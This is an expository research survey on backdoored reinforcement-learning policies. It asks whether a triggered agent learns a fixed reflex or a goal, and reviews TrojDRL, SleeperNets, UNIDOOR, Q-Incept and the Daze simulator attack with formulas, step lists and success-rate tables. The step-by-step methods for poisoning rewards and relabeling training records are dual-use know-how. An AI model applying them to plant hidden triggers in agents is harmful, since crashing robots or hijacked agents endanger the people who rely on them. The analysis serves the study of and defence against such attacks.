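# Triggered reflexes and triggered goals in trojaned reinforcement-learning policies

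## What counts as a triggered reflex or a triggered goal

In reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers have used it to train systems that play Go and Atari games, control robots and drive simulated cars. A trojaned (or backdoored) policy is the result of training that someone has tampered with. The agent behaves normally until a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in what it observes, and then does something the attacker chose.

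One trojaned car might swerve left whenever its camera picks up a particular sticker, whatever lies to its left, which looks like a reflex. Another might respond to the sticker by driving to a different address, taking a detour if the road is closed, which looks like a goal. The difference affects how much harm the car can do. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent which competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an agent that has lost its competence only causes accidents. A triggered reflex is a little worse than an accident because the attacker chooses when it happens, but it doesn't draw on the agent's skills.

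### States, rewards and policies

As an example, an agent moves through a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6 from left to right. Cell 0 is lava and cell 6 is the exit. The agent starts somewhere in between and can step left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches either end.

At each step the environment is in some *state* (here, where the agent, the lava and the exit are). The agent takes an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. In this example, the reward is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards counted for less: $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, counting from zero, and $\gamma$ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. Because of this discounting, the agent gets a higher return by reaching the exit sooner. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that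 walks straight from cell 3 to the exit collects its reward on the third step, for a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. An agent that first steps left needs five steps and gets about 0.66.

A *policy* is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action or probabilities over actions. A *value function* estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state, or from taking a given action in that state. Under the policy "always step right", cell 3 has a value of 0.81 and cell 5, next to the exit, has a value of 1.

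Some policies also have memory. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step, so a trigger that appeared ten steps ago can still affect the agent's current choice. A policy without memory responds to the trigger only while the trigger is in view.

### The attacker's two aims

*BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defending against these attacks, describes a backdoored policy as one that acts like a clean policy on normal inputs but reliably switches to behavior the attacker chose when the trigger is present. The trigger can be a patch of nine pixels in the corner of the screen, or it can be spread over time, such as four particular actions in a row.

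The attacker wants normal performance without the trigger and the chosen behavior with it. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines both aims for the case where the chosen behavior is a single target action $a^+$. Let $\delta(s)$ be the state $s$ with the trigger added. Attack success means pushing $\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))$, the probability that the poisoned policy takes the target action, toward 1 across all states. Stealth means keeping $|V_{\pi^+}(s) - V_{\pi}(s)|$ small, where $V_{\pi^+}$ and $V_{\pi}$ are the values of the poisoned policy and a clean policy on the original task. A victim who tests the agent without the trigger then sees roughly the scores that clean training would have produced.

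The success condition does not include what happens after the target action. A policy that meets it takes that action "irrespective of consequence" (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024, *SleeperNets*). In the 2026 paper's demonstration, a real wheeled robot crosses an intersection and avoids another vehicle, but accelerates and crashes when the trigger is present. The target action was "accelerate", so by the attackers' own measure the attack would have succeeded just as well on an empty road. Someone who saw only the crash might still say that the robot was trying to crash.

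### Action-level and policy-level backdoors

Researchers usually divide these attacks into two types. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls a backdoor *action-level* if each trigger maps to one target action, as when an attacker forces a self-driving car into a sharp turn at a critical moment. It calls a backdoor *policy-level* if each trigger maps to a whole target policy, as when the attacker changes the car's destination from a school to a hospital, regardless of the route it takes. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, adding that the policy-level attacker cares only about whether the objective is achieved, not about the specific actions.

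Ma and colleagues favor action-level attacks because the attacker controls the agent step by step and can stop at any step. A policy-level attacker lacks that precision, needs control over training, and has to retrain the agent to switch the destination from the hospital to a supermarket. Ma and colleagues add that policy-level backdoors need a network with memory, such as an LSTM.

The two families also differ in how success is measured. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered cases in which the agent does what the attacker specified, and for an action-level attack, measuring it can require only a very short observation. Dai and colleagues fire the trigger at one step per episode and count a success if every component of the output action at that step is close enough to the target, regardless of what the agent does afterwards.

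We can't infer from the labels "action-level" and "policy-level" whether a network learned a reflex or a goal, because the labels describe what the attacker specified. For example, an attacker could install "press left forever" as a complete policy, but nothing about it is goal-like.

The word "goal" is also an unreliable guide, because researchers in this field use it loosely. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) defines a trigger as an attribute of the agent's observation that makes the agent behave with an alternative goal. It describes an earlier attack, TrojDRL, in nearly the same words, although TrojDRL rewards the agent for one target action. It also defines a "simple trigger" as any change to an observation that can make the agent behave differently, which would include a change that only sets off a reflex.

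One of their own experiments comes much closer to a goal. They built a grid world in which the agent must reach a green square without stepping in lava. The trigger is a cross or T shape made of lava squares. Once the agent sees the shape, it earns a positive reward only by entering one of those squares, and no particular movement is rewarded in itself. The trained agent went to the shape in 94 of 100 triggered test episodes and to the green square in 97 of 100 untriggered ones. The trigger seems to change the agent's destination, yet Ma and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both list the paper among the action-level attacks. The agent also had no recurrent memory, which seems to conflict with the claim that policy-level backdoors need it. Presumably memory matters when the effect has to outlast the trigger, whereas in this grid world the trigger is also the destination.

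### Three grades of triggered behavior

The alternative is to grade the behavior itself.

A *fixed response* stays the same regardless of the surroundings or the consequences. The swerve at the sticker is one example. Another is a *memorized trajectory*, a long fixed sequence of actions that the agent replays after the trigger. It can look purposeful because a sequence that once led somewhere interesting will lead there again as long as the environment stays the same.

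*Target-seeking behavior* reaches the same result through different actions when the starting point, layout or obstacles change. For example, a car that takes a detour to reach the wrong address is seeking a target.

*Outcome-sensitive behavior* is target-seeking and also stops or changes when the result loses its worth.

The extra condition in the last grade comes from the study of animal learning, which has a fairly strict standard for calling an action goal-directed. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, require that the action respond to changes both in its causal link to its consequences and in the value of those consequences. Dolan and Dayan's *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) gives much the same criteria and specifies that the outcome must be desirable at the moment of choice. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants fails the value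 criterion, even if it is skilled at reaching the lever. Target-seeking behavior is therefore a triggered goal in a weak sense, and only outcome-sensitive behavior would meet these psychologists' standard.

A skeptic might say that a neural-network policy has no goals at all, since it is only a mapping from observations to actions. The premise is right, but it holds for every policy, including one that can find the cheese in any maze. The maze-solver's mapping happens to contain, for each layout, the step that leads toward the cheese. Being a mapping rules nothing out, so what separates the grades is how the triggered behavior changes when the world changes. (The opposite complaint, that any behavior whatever maximizes some reward, takes a scoring rule to answer.)

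### The corridor with a trigger

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to the corridor, a flashing light that stays on for the whole episode. In triggered episodes, the attacker gives the agent a reward of 1 for reaching the lava and 0 for reaching the exit. From cell 3, the agent does best by stepping left three times, for a return of 0.81. A different attacker gives no reward for reaching the lava, but gives 1 for each step left and -1 for each step right while the light flashes. The best policy for these rewards is also to step left in every cell.

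At least two rules fit what either agent learns:

- when the light flashes, step left;
- when the light flashes, step toward the lava.

In this corridor, the two rules always lead to the same action, because the lava is to the left of every cell the agent can stand in. More training episodes there would not produce an observation on which the rules differ. Both attackers can report a success rate of 100%, whether they count steps to the left or deaths in lava. But neither can be sure that the agent learned the rule they meant to reward. The attacker who rewarded deaths in lava may have an agent that just steps left.

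Swapping the lava and the exit makes the two rules produce different behavior. The agent that steps left now walks out of the exit unharmed, while the agent that seeks lava turns right and dies. If the attacker counts left steps as successes, the left-stepping agent scores 100% and the lava-seeking agent scores 0%. If the attacker counts deaths, the scores are reversed.

| Change to the triggered corridor | "Step left" (fixed response) | "Reach the lava" (target-seeking) | "Reach the lava while it pays" (outcome-sensitive) |
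|---|---|---|---|
| None | Goes left into the lava | Goes left into the lava | Goes left into the lava |
| Lava and exit trade places | Goes left to the exit | Goes right into the lava | Goes right into the lava |
| A wall blocks the way left, with a gap to one side | Pushes against the wall | Goes round through the gap | Goes round through the gap |
| Lava stops paying, and the agent has information that shows it | Goes left into the lava | Goes left into the lava | Stops, or goes elsewhere |

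Something very like the swap has happened in real experiments, with no attacker and no trigger. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same behavior in training, and the networks had learned whichever rule was presumably easier. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

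CoinRun agents jumped gaps and dodged enemies on the way to the right-hand end, so they were seeking a target, though not the one their designers intended. In a bare corridor, "press left" and "get to the left end by whatever means" look the same until someone adds the wall in the table's third row. We therefore need to find out both whether a triggered agent seeks a target and, if so, which one.

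Moving one object rarely settles the second point, which goal the agent is pursuing. If the triggered agent turns right after the swap, it may be heading for the lava or avoiding the exit, which has moved to the left. An experimenter can separate these by putting both on the right, with the lava nearer. An agent seeking the lava would then go right, and one avoiding the exit would go left. Other hypotheses will always remain, and each will need another layout to test it. Langosco and colleagues ran extra tests in CoinRun that favored "move right" over "move to the wall", but they concede that other objectives might explain the behavior in their experiments.

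For the test to be informative, the agent must also be able to detect what the tester moved. If the corridor agent receives only its own cell number and the flashing light, moving the lava doesn't change its input, so its policy gives the same output. Such an agent cannot seek lava, whatever behavior its attacker rewarded.

Outside the toy case, there is still no established methodology for attributing goals to language model agents, according to Arghal, Chen and colleagues in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They had a language model navigate small grid mazes and found that mirroring or rotating the mazes, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance, which is good evidence of target-seeking. But when they left a key in a maze with no door to open, the model picked it up in 17% of runs,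 so even an agent that nearly always reaches its target can be drawn to other things on the way. They also looked for maps and plans in the network's internal activity. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this kind of probing avoids the difficulty of attributing goals, because it depends on what the internal states mean, just as behavioral measures depend on what the tester assumes a goal to be.

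A failed test for goal-directedness is harder to interpret than a passed one. Balleine and Dezfouli complain that researchers often call an action a habit merely because it failed such tests, when the animal may have been confused or forgetful. Similarly, in the corridor, an agent that has never encountered lava on its right may walk left after the swap because "step left" is all it learned, or because its network handles the unfamiliar layout badly. One way to check is to turn the light off and see whether the agent can still find the exit in the swapped corridor. If it can't, we learn very little about the trigger from seeing it walk left with the light on.

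## How single-action attacks train a fixed response

The simplest way to plant a triggered action is to pay the agent for taking it. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, did this to agents that were learning six Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. Their attacker cannot change the network's design or the learning algorithm, but can tamper with what passes between the agent and the game, namely the states (here, images of the screen), the actions and the rewards. The attack runs alongside ordinary training:

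1. At regular intervals, the attacker stamps a patch of three by three pixels onto the top left corner of the image.
2. The agent chooses an action. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker overrides this choice, substituting the target action half the time and some other action the rest of the time. In the weaker version, the agent's choice stands.
3. The attacker replaces the game's reward with +1 if the action was the target action and with -1 if it was anything else.
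4. The learning algorithm updates the network as usual.

Stamping the patch on 20,000 of the 80 million training states, or one in 4,000, was enough to train the fixed response. The agents then took the target action in 99% to 100% of the states that carried the patch, and without the patch they played about as well as normally trained agents.

The -1 matters as much as the +1 because the learning algorithm strengthens an action according to its *advantage*, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and $V(s)$ is the value of the state. If every action earned +1 in stamped states, $V(s)$ would rise for those states and the reward would not favor any action over the others.

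Kiourti and colleagues also tried an attack that rewards any action. For each stamped state, the attacker picks an action at random and gives it a reward of +1. The resulting agent responds to the patch by choosing among the available actions without favoring any one. This attack needed more stamped states than the fixed-action attack.

### A collapse in play is not an aim to fail

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle. Kiourti and colleagues started from a random point in the game and counted the states until the agent lost a life, both with the patch on every image and without it.

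| Breakout agent | Mean states to a lost life, patch on | Mean states to a lost life, patch off |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed action, attacker overrides choices in training | 24 | 660 |
| Fixed action, attacker leaves choices alone | 26 | 621 |
| Random action | 20 | 741 |
| Clean agent | 723 | 613 |

(The clean agent's two figures differ by less than a third of their standard deviations, so the patch probably does nothing to it.)

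The first agent loses quickly when it sees the patch, but this doesn't show that it is trying to lose. The random-action agent loses just as quickly, and it isn't trying to do anything. About 20 states pass between one hit of the ball and the next, which is close to the shortest time in which an agent can lose a life. Any agent that stops tracking the ball will lose a life in roughly that time, whether it repeats one action, moves at random, or avoids the ball on purpose.

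The training also makes it unlikely that the agent learned to aim at losing. Kiourti and colleagues define the attacker's objective as the largest possible drop in the agent's score, but none of the rewards they gave in stamped states depended on the score, so the agent got no reward for lowering it. Only one state in 4,000 was stamped, so the agent would hardly ever have met two in a row during training. It got its +1 for a single nudge of the paddle and went back to normal play, usually with plenty of time to catch the ball. The long run of stamped images that makes it lose in the test was new to it.

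A closer look at the play could still have revealed an agent with the goal of losing. Such an agent would move its paddle away from a ball about to land on it, while an agent stuck on "move right" would catch any ball that came down by the right-hand wall.

An agent can do much worse than chance without trying to fail, as Ma and colleagues' results from simple control tasks show. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart left and right to balance a pole on top of it. Their backdoored agent normally kept the pole up for an average of 495 steps. When they held the trigger on, the agent pushed in one direction at every step and kept the pole up for only about 10, well below what random pushing achieves. In Lunar Lander, firing the main engine continuously lowered the average score from 238 to -859, again far worse than random play. A constant action can do worse than random actions because random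 actions sometimes cancel each other out.

MountainCar is a useful example because the triggered action pushes the car toward the goal. The car starts in a valley and has to rock back and forth to gather enough speed to climb the hill on the right. The agent normally needs 127 steps, and a random policy needs about 7,300. With the trigger held on, the car accelerates to the right at every step and fails to climb the hill within the 10,000 steps allowed. A fixed response of accelerating right explains both the push toward the goal and the failure to reach it, without assuming that the agent is trying to reach the top or trying to avoid it.

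### Where a fixed payment fails

TrojDRL uses a poisoned reward of fixed size, so the return for an action in a triggered state is that reward plus $\gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. The second term barely affects the choice of action in Breakout, because one bad paddle move leaves the agent with nearly the same future reward as a good one. In a driving task, if the target action leads straight into another car, the loss of future reward can easily outweigh the difference of 2 between the poisoned rewards for the target action and any other action.

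In their work on the SleeperNets attack, Rathbun and colleagues built two small tasks to show that rewards of $+c$ and $-c$ can fail no matter how large $c$ is.

In the first task, the agent sees the trigger in the starting state. The target action earns $c$ and nothing after that. The other action costs $c$ but leads to a state called "Survive", where the agent can go on earning $c$ at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, the target action has a return of 1. The other action has a return of $-1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 8$. Raising $c$ scales both numbers equally, so it doesn't help. The best policy is to disobey the trigger once in order to collect more payments later. (Rathbun and colleagues put the threshold for this at $\gamma > 1/2$, but their sum leaves the first later payment undiscounted. With the usual discounting the threshold is $2/3$. The conclusion is the same, since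 practitioners nearly always use rates well above either.)

In the second task, the attack damages normal behavior. The agent can reach the finish by a fast path or by a slow path that passes through one more state. Each state along the way carries the trigger with probability $\beta$, and the agent can earn $c$ in a triggered state, so the slow path gives it one more chance to do so. If the finish is worth $c$, the slow path has the higher return whenever $\gamma > 1 - \beta$. The agent then takes the slow path even when no trigger is present, which a victim might notice.

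This second example is weaker at realistic settings. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the attacker would have to trigger more than 1% of states, and these attacks generally trigger far fewer. The problem returns if the attacker's rewards are much larger than the task's own. If finishing the task earns a reward of $F$, the condition becomes $\beta c > (1-\gamma)F$, so an attacker's reward of 40 against a finishing reward of 1 would cause the problem at any trigger rate above 0.025%.

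Both examples have the same cause. A fixed reward gives the agent one more source of reward, and a good learner will weigh it against all the others. The agent's response then depends on consequences, so an attacker who wants an unconditional response has to eliminate this trade-off.

### Cancelling the future

Rathbun and colleagues get rid of it by subtracting the future from the payment. Let $V(s')$ be the value of the next state under the agent's current policy. In a triggered state, the agent receives

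$$R' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s'),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a = a^+]$ is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise. The return for the action is this reward plus the discounted value of what follows, $R' + \gamma V(s')$, and the two future terms cancel.

Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and a next state with a value of 10. The target action gets a reward of $1 - 9 = -8$, and the discounted value of the next state adds 9, for a return of 1. Any other action that leads to the same state has a return of $0 - 9 + 9 = 0$. The next state's value cancels out of both returns. The table adds a case in which the target action causes a crash, with a next state value of -50, and compares this reward scheme with a fixed reward of 1 or -1.

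| Action in a triggered state | Value of next state | Return with fixed payment | Payment in SleeperNets | Return in SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target action, nothing happens | 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 - 9 = -8 | -8 + 9 = 1 |
| Target action, crash follows | -50 | -1 × 45 + 1 = -44 | 1 + 45 = 46 | 46 - 45 = 1 |
| Other action, nothing happens | 10 | -1 + 9 = 8 | 0 - 9 = -9 | -9 + 9 = 0 |

With the fixed reward, the agent should take the target action when it is harmless (10 against 8) and refuse when it means a crash (-44 against 8). With the SleeperNets reward, it should take the target action every time, because the attacker raises the reward by exactly enough to offset any loss that follows.

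The general result is short enough to derive here. Averaged over the actions that a policy $\pi$ might take in the triggered state $\delta(s)$, the value of that state in the altered task is

$$V_\pi(\delta(s)) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \delta(s)) \left( \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s') + \gamma V(s') \right) = \pi(a^+ \mid \delta(s)).$$

If an action can lead to several next states, the terms cancel for each of them. The value of a triggered state therefore equals the probability that the agent takes the target action there (Lemma 1 of the paper). If the agent takes it 80% of the time, the state's value is 0.8. Since no probability exceeds 1, a policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it takes the target action with probability 1 in every one of them (Theorem 1).

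A second correction protects the agent's normal behavior. When a step leads from a normal state into a triggered one, the attacker adjusts that step's reward so that the agent values the triggered state as if the trigger weren't there. A policy is then optimal in the normal states of the altered task exactly when it is optimal in the original task. The proofs assume that triggered states never occur naturally and that each one corresponds to a single normal state.

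This construction trains a reflex by design. In the corridor with a flashing light, the attacker rewarded deaths in lava, so the agent had a reason to find out where the lava was. Under SleeperNets, by contrast, information about obstacles, other cars or the likely result of an action cannot raise the agent's return in a triggered state, because every result is worth the same. Rathbun and colleagues describe the return in these states as "agnostic to future consequences". The agent therefore gains nothing by meeting the psychologists' standard for goal-directed action.

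In practice the attacker doesn't know $V(s')$ exactly. The working version of SleeperNets waits until an episode ends and estimates the value from the rewards the agent collected from $s'$ onward. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who does this to an agent learning live needs direct control over the victim's training process. The rewards the attacker inserts can also become very large, like the 46 in the table, and a victim who checks for outliers may spot them. Some later attacks relabel actions or alter the simulator instead.

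The working version has two parameters, the size of the fixed part, $c$, and a weight, $\alpha$, that sets how much of the future the attacker subtracts, from none at $\alpha = 0$ to all of it at $\alpha = 1$. The effect of $\alpha$ differs a lot between tasks. In Breakout and the robot-driving task Safety Car, the agents took the target action in 100% of triggered states at every setting. In Car Racing, where the target action was "turn right" and a badly timed turn easily spins the car, the success rate at the larger value of $c$ was 22% with $\alpha = 0$, 74% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 100% with $\alpha = 1$.

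Agents mostly avoided the dangerous turn when future rewards still mattered and made it when they didn't, which seems to reflect the trade-off. This evidence is only suggestive, because changing $\alpha$ also changes the size and variability of the rewards, and results at the middle setting varied enormously between training runs. Cancelling also isn't always necessary, since in Highway Merge, a driving task, the attack succeeded even at $\alpha = 0$ once $c$ was 30 or 40.

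### From optimal policies to trained networks

Theorem 1 is about optimal policies. A real agent is a network trained for a limited time on a sample of states, and the theorem leaves two questions about it unanswered.

A network could follow the rule "always accelerate" through a direct link from the trigger to the accelerator or through a less direct route, and there is a little evidence on how it does so. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined agents with single-action backdoors and found that the weights most strongly tied to the backdoor were few and unusually large. In one case that they present as typical, they compared the directions in which 64 states would each push the network's weights during learning. The direction for the one triggered state was nearly at right angles to the rest, so learning the triggered response had little to do with learning the task.

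That is roughly what one would expect of a shortcut added to a working policy. An agent that used its ordinary driving skills to pursue a triggered goal would presumably show more overlap, but overlap alone wouldn't show that it had a goal. When Ma, Lin and colleagues applied a standard technique that rescales the network's weights, the directions lined up almost perfectly, even though the attacker was still training a single action.

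Kiourti and colleagues got a less clear result when they took the states in which a backdoored Breakout agent chose the target action and sorted them into two groups by the activity in the network's last layer. A common detection method relies on triggered states forming their own group, but here they were grouped with some of the normal states, even when 10% of the training states had carried the patch. They separated only when the researchers asked for three groups. The last layer therefore seems to have already had two patterns of activity for that action in normal states, with the triggered states resembling one of them.

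The other open question is how the response extends to new states. The theorem covers every state of the training task with the trigger added, but not states outside that task, such as a track with a different surface or a new road layout. Even within the task, the network has to generalize from very few examples. In Breakout, Rathbun and colleagues needed to add the trigger to only about 0.001% of the training states. A network may learn to accelerate in every state that carries the trigger, or only in states that resemble the triggered training examples, and the reward doesn't determine which.

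### What the success rates measure

Researchers judge these attacks mainly by the attack success rate. To measure it, Rathbun and colleagues let the agent play an episode normally, add the trigger to each observation, and calculate the probability that the agent takes the target action. SleeperNets averaged 100% in all six of their tasks, which included the Atari game Qbert and a simulation of bitcoin trading, and its agents kept at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return. The success rate of the weaker version of TrojDRL ranged from 57.2% in Highway Merge to 99.8% in Breakout. BadRL, a fixed-reward attack that targets the moments when the target action would do the most harm, ranged from 0.2% to 99.3%.

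TrojDRL did best where a single wrong action does little harm. It reached 97.5% in the bitcoin task, which Rathbun and colleagues suggest is because the agent can reverse a bad trade the next day. They attribute the difficulty of Highway Merge to the collisions that the target action, merging right, can cause. Both explanations fit an agent that weighs the attacker's reward for the target action against the harm the action does.

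But a success rate can also be low because the attacker has nothing to reward. In tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the exact torque on a robot's joint, the agent may almost never take the target action by chance. Ma and colleagues had this problem with their own attack, UNIDOOR, in games where several agents chase one another. UNIDOOR sometimes replaces the agent's action with the target action, and when they removed this step, the average success rate in those games fell from 53.3% to 9.5%.

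UNIDOOR's main idea is to adjust the payment during training. In a preliminary study of 38 backdoors, Ma and colleagues found that no single payment worked in every task. Larger payments made the triggered action more reliable and the normal behavior worse. Their attacker therefore watches both:

- It leaves the agent alone at first, because the triggered response is so much easier to learn than the task that it could take over the training.
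- It then raises the payment while the triggered response lags behind its expected progress.
- Once the response is established, it narrows the range of payments step by step, lowering the payment if normal performance slips and raising it if the attack does.

UNIDOOR keeps future rewards in the agent's return, whereas SleeperNets removes them. It looks for a reward for the target action that is large enough to outweigh those future rewards in most states. In principle, then, a UNIDOOR agent might still not take the target action where the consequences are bad enough. Ma and colleagues nonetheless treat the triggered task as needing no planning, since each trigger has one correct action and the agent has no trade-offs to balance.

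Tests of UNIDOOR covered 11 tasks and 53 backdoor designs. For agents with one backdoor, its average success rate was 85.0%, compared with 57.6% for TrojDRL's rewards of 1 and -1. UNIDOOR's agents also had slightly better normal performance. With several backdoors in the same agent, UNIDOOR's average success rate was 67.7%.

Ma, Lin and colleagues then compared four attacks on nine tasks with 47 backdoor designs. To study *plasticity interventions*, adjustments to training that help a network keep learning, they ran 14,664 cases with different attacks and interventions. The table gives average success rates without any intervention for their three robotic tasks, next to the figures from the earlier papers.

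| Attack | Rathbun and colleagues, six tasks | Ma and colleagues, one backdoor | Ma, Lin and colleagues, robots, backdoor planted during training | Ma, Lin and colleagues, robots, backdoor added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 57.2% to 99.8% | 57.6% | 97.4% | 34.4% |
| BadRL | 0.2% to 99.3% | 29.8% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| SleeperNets | 100% | – | 49.3% | 9.9% |
| UNIDOOR | – | 85.0% | 88.8% | 26.4% |

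SleeperNets falls from 100% to 49.3%, and to 9.9% if the attacker starts with an already trained agent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does show how far a trained network can be from the optimal policy. The two experiments also used different settings. Rathbun and colleagues chose $c$ and $\alpha$ for each task and divided continuous actions into a few discrete ones. Ma, Lin and colleagues fixed $c$ at 5 and $\alpha$ at 0.5 for every task, so the attacker subtracted only half of the future return, and their robots had to match continuous actions.

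Most of the plasticity interventions made the attacks less successful, particularly on agents that had finished training. The exception was sharpness-aware minimization, which steers training toward solutions that still perform well after small changes to the weights. On the robotic tasks, it raised the average success rate of backdoors added afterwards from 17.8% to 32.6%.

A high success rate is decent evidence of a fixed response. If an agent merges right in every state of an episode, with cars in different places each time, it probably isn't trying to crash, because crashing would sometimes require steering left. But this evidence only covers states that the agent reaches while behaving normally. In Rathbun and colleagues' procedure, the triggered action doesn't affect the rest of the episode, so the agent never reaches the odd positions that several triggered actions in a row would put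 it in. The procedure also doesn't include moving an obstacle to see whether the response changes.

An intermediate rate such as 57% is harder to interpret. The agent may have learned the response poorly and be failing at random, or it may be taking the target action where that is safe and avoiding it where it is dangerous. Both could produce the same average. Grouping the triggered states by whether the target action would have been safe or dangerous would help distinguish the two explanations, and it would need no new training. A poorly learned reflex should fail about equally often in both groups, unless the dangerous states are also the unfamiliar ones.

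## Attacks that teach the agent to expect good results from the target action

A backdoored agent can take the target action while still pursuing its ordinary objective, because it was trained on false information about where its actions lead. This differs from both a triggered reflex and a triggered goal. For example, a trojaned car could turn off the road while trying to reach its destination, because its training data paired the trigger and the turn with safe arrivals.

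Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) instead changed what the agent is rewarded for. In *Backdoors in DRL*, they trained agents in a grid world where, when the trigger is present, entering lava earns a positive reward and reaching the exit earns nothing. An agent in that environment would be correct to expect a reward from lava whenever the trigger is present.

### Why limited rewards fail

SleeperNets, which cancels future rewards, only works if the attacker can insert rewards of any size. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) argue in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption is often unrealistic, because many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range. In Qbert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL inserted rewards as high as 6 and as low as -5.

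They use a task with two actions to show what happens when the attacker must stay within the range. From the starting state, the target action ends the episode and earns nothing. The other action leads to a state called "Prosper", where the agent earns 1 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, those rewards are worth $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$.

Now the attacker adds the trigger to the starting state. With rewards limited to between 0 and 1, it can at most give a reward of 1 for the target action and 0 for the other. The target action is then worth 1 and the alternative is still worth 9, so a good learner ignores the trigger. The stronger version of TrojDRL forces the agent to try the target action more often, but this changes neither value and only gives the agent more chances to learn that the action is worth 1. To make the target action the better choice, the attacker would have to exceed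 the limit and reward it with more than 9, or more than 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

### Relabeling good steps

The solution in the 2025 paper is to change what seems to follow from the target action. The practical version, Q-Incept, edits the stored record of an episode after the agent has played it and before the learning algorithm uses it:

1. The attacker trains its own value network on the agent's normal play, to estimate how good each action was compared with the agent's usual choices.
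2. It picks a small share of the steps, favoring those where the action was especially good or especially bad, and adds the trigger to the stored observations.
3. If the action was good, the attacker relabels it as the target action and raises the reward to the highest seen so far. A bad action keeps its label and, unless it happens to be the target action, gets the lowest reward seen so far.
4. The attacker adjusts the reward of the preceding step to offset the change, as far as the limits allow, so that the agent's view of normal states stays accurate.

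The attack leaves the record of what happened next unchanged. In the two-action task, when the agent chose the other action and did well, the altered record shows the trigger, the target action and the same good outcome. The target action is now worth $1 + 9 = 10$ and the alternative 9, so the ranking has reversed, even though every reward is still within the permitted range.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this works in general. The value of the target action in a triggered state $\delta(s)$ is

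$$Q(\delta(s), a^+) = \max_a Q(s,a) + b,$$

where $b$ is a bonus that is never negative. Every other action keeps its usual value minus a penalty. The target action therefore borrows the value of whatever was best in that state, and nothing can beat it. The best behavior in normal states stays the same as in the original task.

They then compared three attacks on agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and limited all three to rewards within the task's natural range. CAGE-2 is a simulated exercise in defending a computer network.

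| Task | Target action | Share of steps with trigger | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | Move right | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | Move down | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| CAGE-2 | Do nothing | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | Merge right | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
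| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |

All three attacks succeed in Breakout, but the older ones fail in Frogger, where moving down at the wrong time can end the attempt immediately. This fits the trade-off between reward and consequences described earlier, which Q-Incept seems to avoid by falsifying the consequences.

Two further experiments support this reading. When the researchers kept Q-Incept's choice of steps and its rewards but left out the relabeling, its success rate in CAGE-2 stayed below 5%. In Highway Merge, they suspected that agents learn the task too quickly for the attacker's value network to keep up. Giving the attacker an already fully trained network raised the success rate to 93.4%, which suggests that more convincing false data makes the backdoor more reliable.

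### A simulator that hides the consequences

Q-Incept has to read and change rewards, but Daze, the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, does neither. The attacker supplies the simulator, which receives an action and returns the next observation, while the victim computes the rewards separately.

Occasionally the simulator adds the trigger to an observation. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out, but returns the same scene without the trigger and lets the agent continue. If the agent responds with anything else, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for several steps and marks the observations so that the agent can recognize this "dazed" condition.

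In the corridor from the first section, suppose the target action is "step left" and the agent sees the trigger in cell 1, next to the lava. If it takes any other action, it must then take eight random steps, as in the main experiments by Rathbun and colleagues.

| Agent in cell 1 | Return for stepping left | Return for stepping right |
|---|---|---|
| Real corridor | 0 | 0.66 |
| Daze simulator, trigger present | 0.59 | 0.11 |

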